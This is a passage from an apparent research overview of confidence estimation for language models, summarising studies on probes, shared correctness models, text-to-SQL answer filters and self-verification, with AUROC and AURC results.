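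Probes work on many post-trained models. Eusebi and colleagues tested their probe on nine instruction-tuned models and five datasets. It gave a lower AURC than the probability of the chosen option in 41 of the 45 combinations, and in the other four its AURC was higher by at most 0.002. But each probe needed about 8,000 graded answers from the same dataset, which a developer whose users ask unpredictable questions won't have.

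### Learning from past answers

A confidence score can come from a different model than the one that wrote the answer. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict whether another model's answer was right, using past answers and their grades. To test whether a model has any advantage in judging itself, they first trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether a model would get an MMLU question right, given only the question. Each was about as good at predicting the other's success as its own. When the models also saw the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the right answers.

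They then trained one Qwen3-8B model on the records of eight different models. Its AUROC was usually higher than that of a similar model trained only on the target's own answers:

| Model under assessment | Trained on that model's answers | Trained on eight models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Phi-3-mini, not among the eight | 0.853 | 0.876 |
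| Qwen3-32B, not among the eight | 0.876 | 0.877 |

Llama3-70B's own estimates of whether its answers were right had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the shared correctness model. At a risk of 5%, the shared model allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama's own confidence and 10.8% more than a correctness model trained for Llama alone. It took about an eighth of a second per answer because it reads the response rather than generating one.

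The shared model's ranking of answers carried over to new questions, but its confidence values needed correcting. Xiao and colleagues trained it on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA, where its AUROC was 0.896, the same as that of a model trained on TriviaQA. Its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the model trained on TriviaQA. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data lowered its ECE to 0.031 and left its AUROC unchanged. Selective prediction depends on the ranking, so a user in this position needs only enough graded answers to set a threshold.

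If an outside model can judge answers this well, it matters less that accuracy training makes the answering model's own confidence unreliable. But trained judges don't always generalize so easily. The classifier that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA answers did much worse on unfamiliar datasets.

*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) found a similar drop in a more technical task. GPT-4o-mini turned 800 questions into database queries and got 45% of them right. Models trained to recognise correct queries had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.80 on databases they had seen in training, but about 0.66 on new ones. More varied training databases, a larger model and explanations written by a stronger judge all failed to close the gap.

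Self-consistency over eight queries also did poorly, with an AUROC of 0.675. Even its most confident group of queries contained too many errors to be useful. Repeated sampling can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time, and difficult queries probably contain many such mistakes. Large models that read the question and the query did better without special training. GPT-4o reached 0.77 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.78. Combining them gave 0.82 because they made different mistakes. With a target risk of 30%, the combination answered 27% of the questions and got 24% of those wrong.

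For known databases, the trained filter was still the better choice. It was a small classifier that needed no language model call, and at a target risk of 20% it let the system answer 21% of the questions, compared with 9% for GPT-4o as a judge and 1% for self-consistency.

### Asking the model to check its own answer

Self-verification, which asks the model whether its own answer is right, needs neither graded answers nor a second model. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested it on ARC-Challenge and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model chose the option with the highest average log-likelihood per token, then saw its choice and gave a probability to "True". Phalod compared this score with the likelihood behind the original choice. He also tested a version that adds up the log-likelihoods without averaging, which requires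 no second step. The table gives AURC:

| Model and test | Average likelihood | Self-verification | Summed likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.364 | 0.143 | 0.154 |
| Phi-2, ARC-Challenge | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.233 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.416 | 0.371 | 0.266 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.514 | 0.605 | 0.581 |

On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B could answer 46% of the questions at a 10% error rate with self-verification, compared with less than 1% with average likelihood. On TruthfulQA, self-verification helped this model much less and made others worse. TinyLlama, the smallest model, had an AUROC of 0.36 there, which means it tended to give its wrong answers higher confidence than its right ones. A model that has learned a misconception will probably repeat it when asked to check its answer, although the two tests differ in too many ways to prove that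 this explains the gap between them.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. On TruthfulQA, asking Qwen2.5-1.5B to audit the answer instead of simply judging it raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.62, so a developer would have to test the prompt as well as the model.

Summed likelihood often matched or beat self-verification, but it also chose different answers, so its results don't always reflect better ranking. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, self-verification had an AUROC of 0.89 and summed likelihood 0.75, yet their AURCs were almost equal, which suggests that summed likelihood picked the right option more often. Applying self-verification to the answers chosen by summed likelihood might have beaten both methods, but Phalod applied it only to those chosen by average likelihood.
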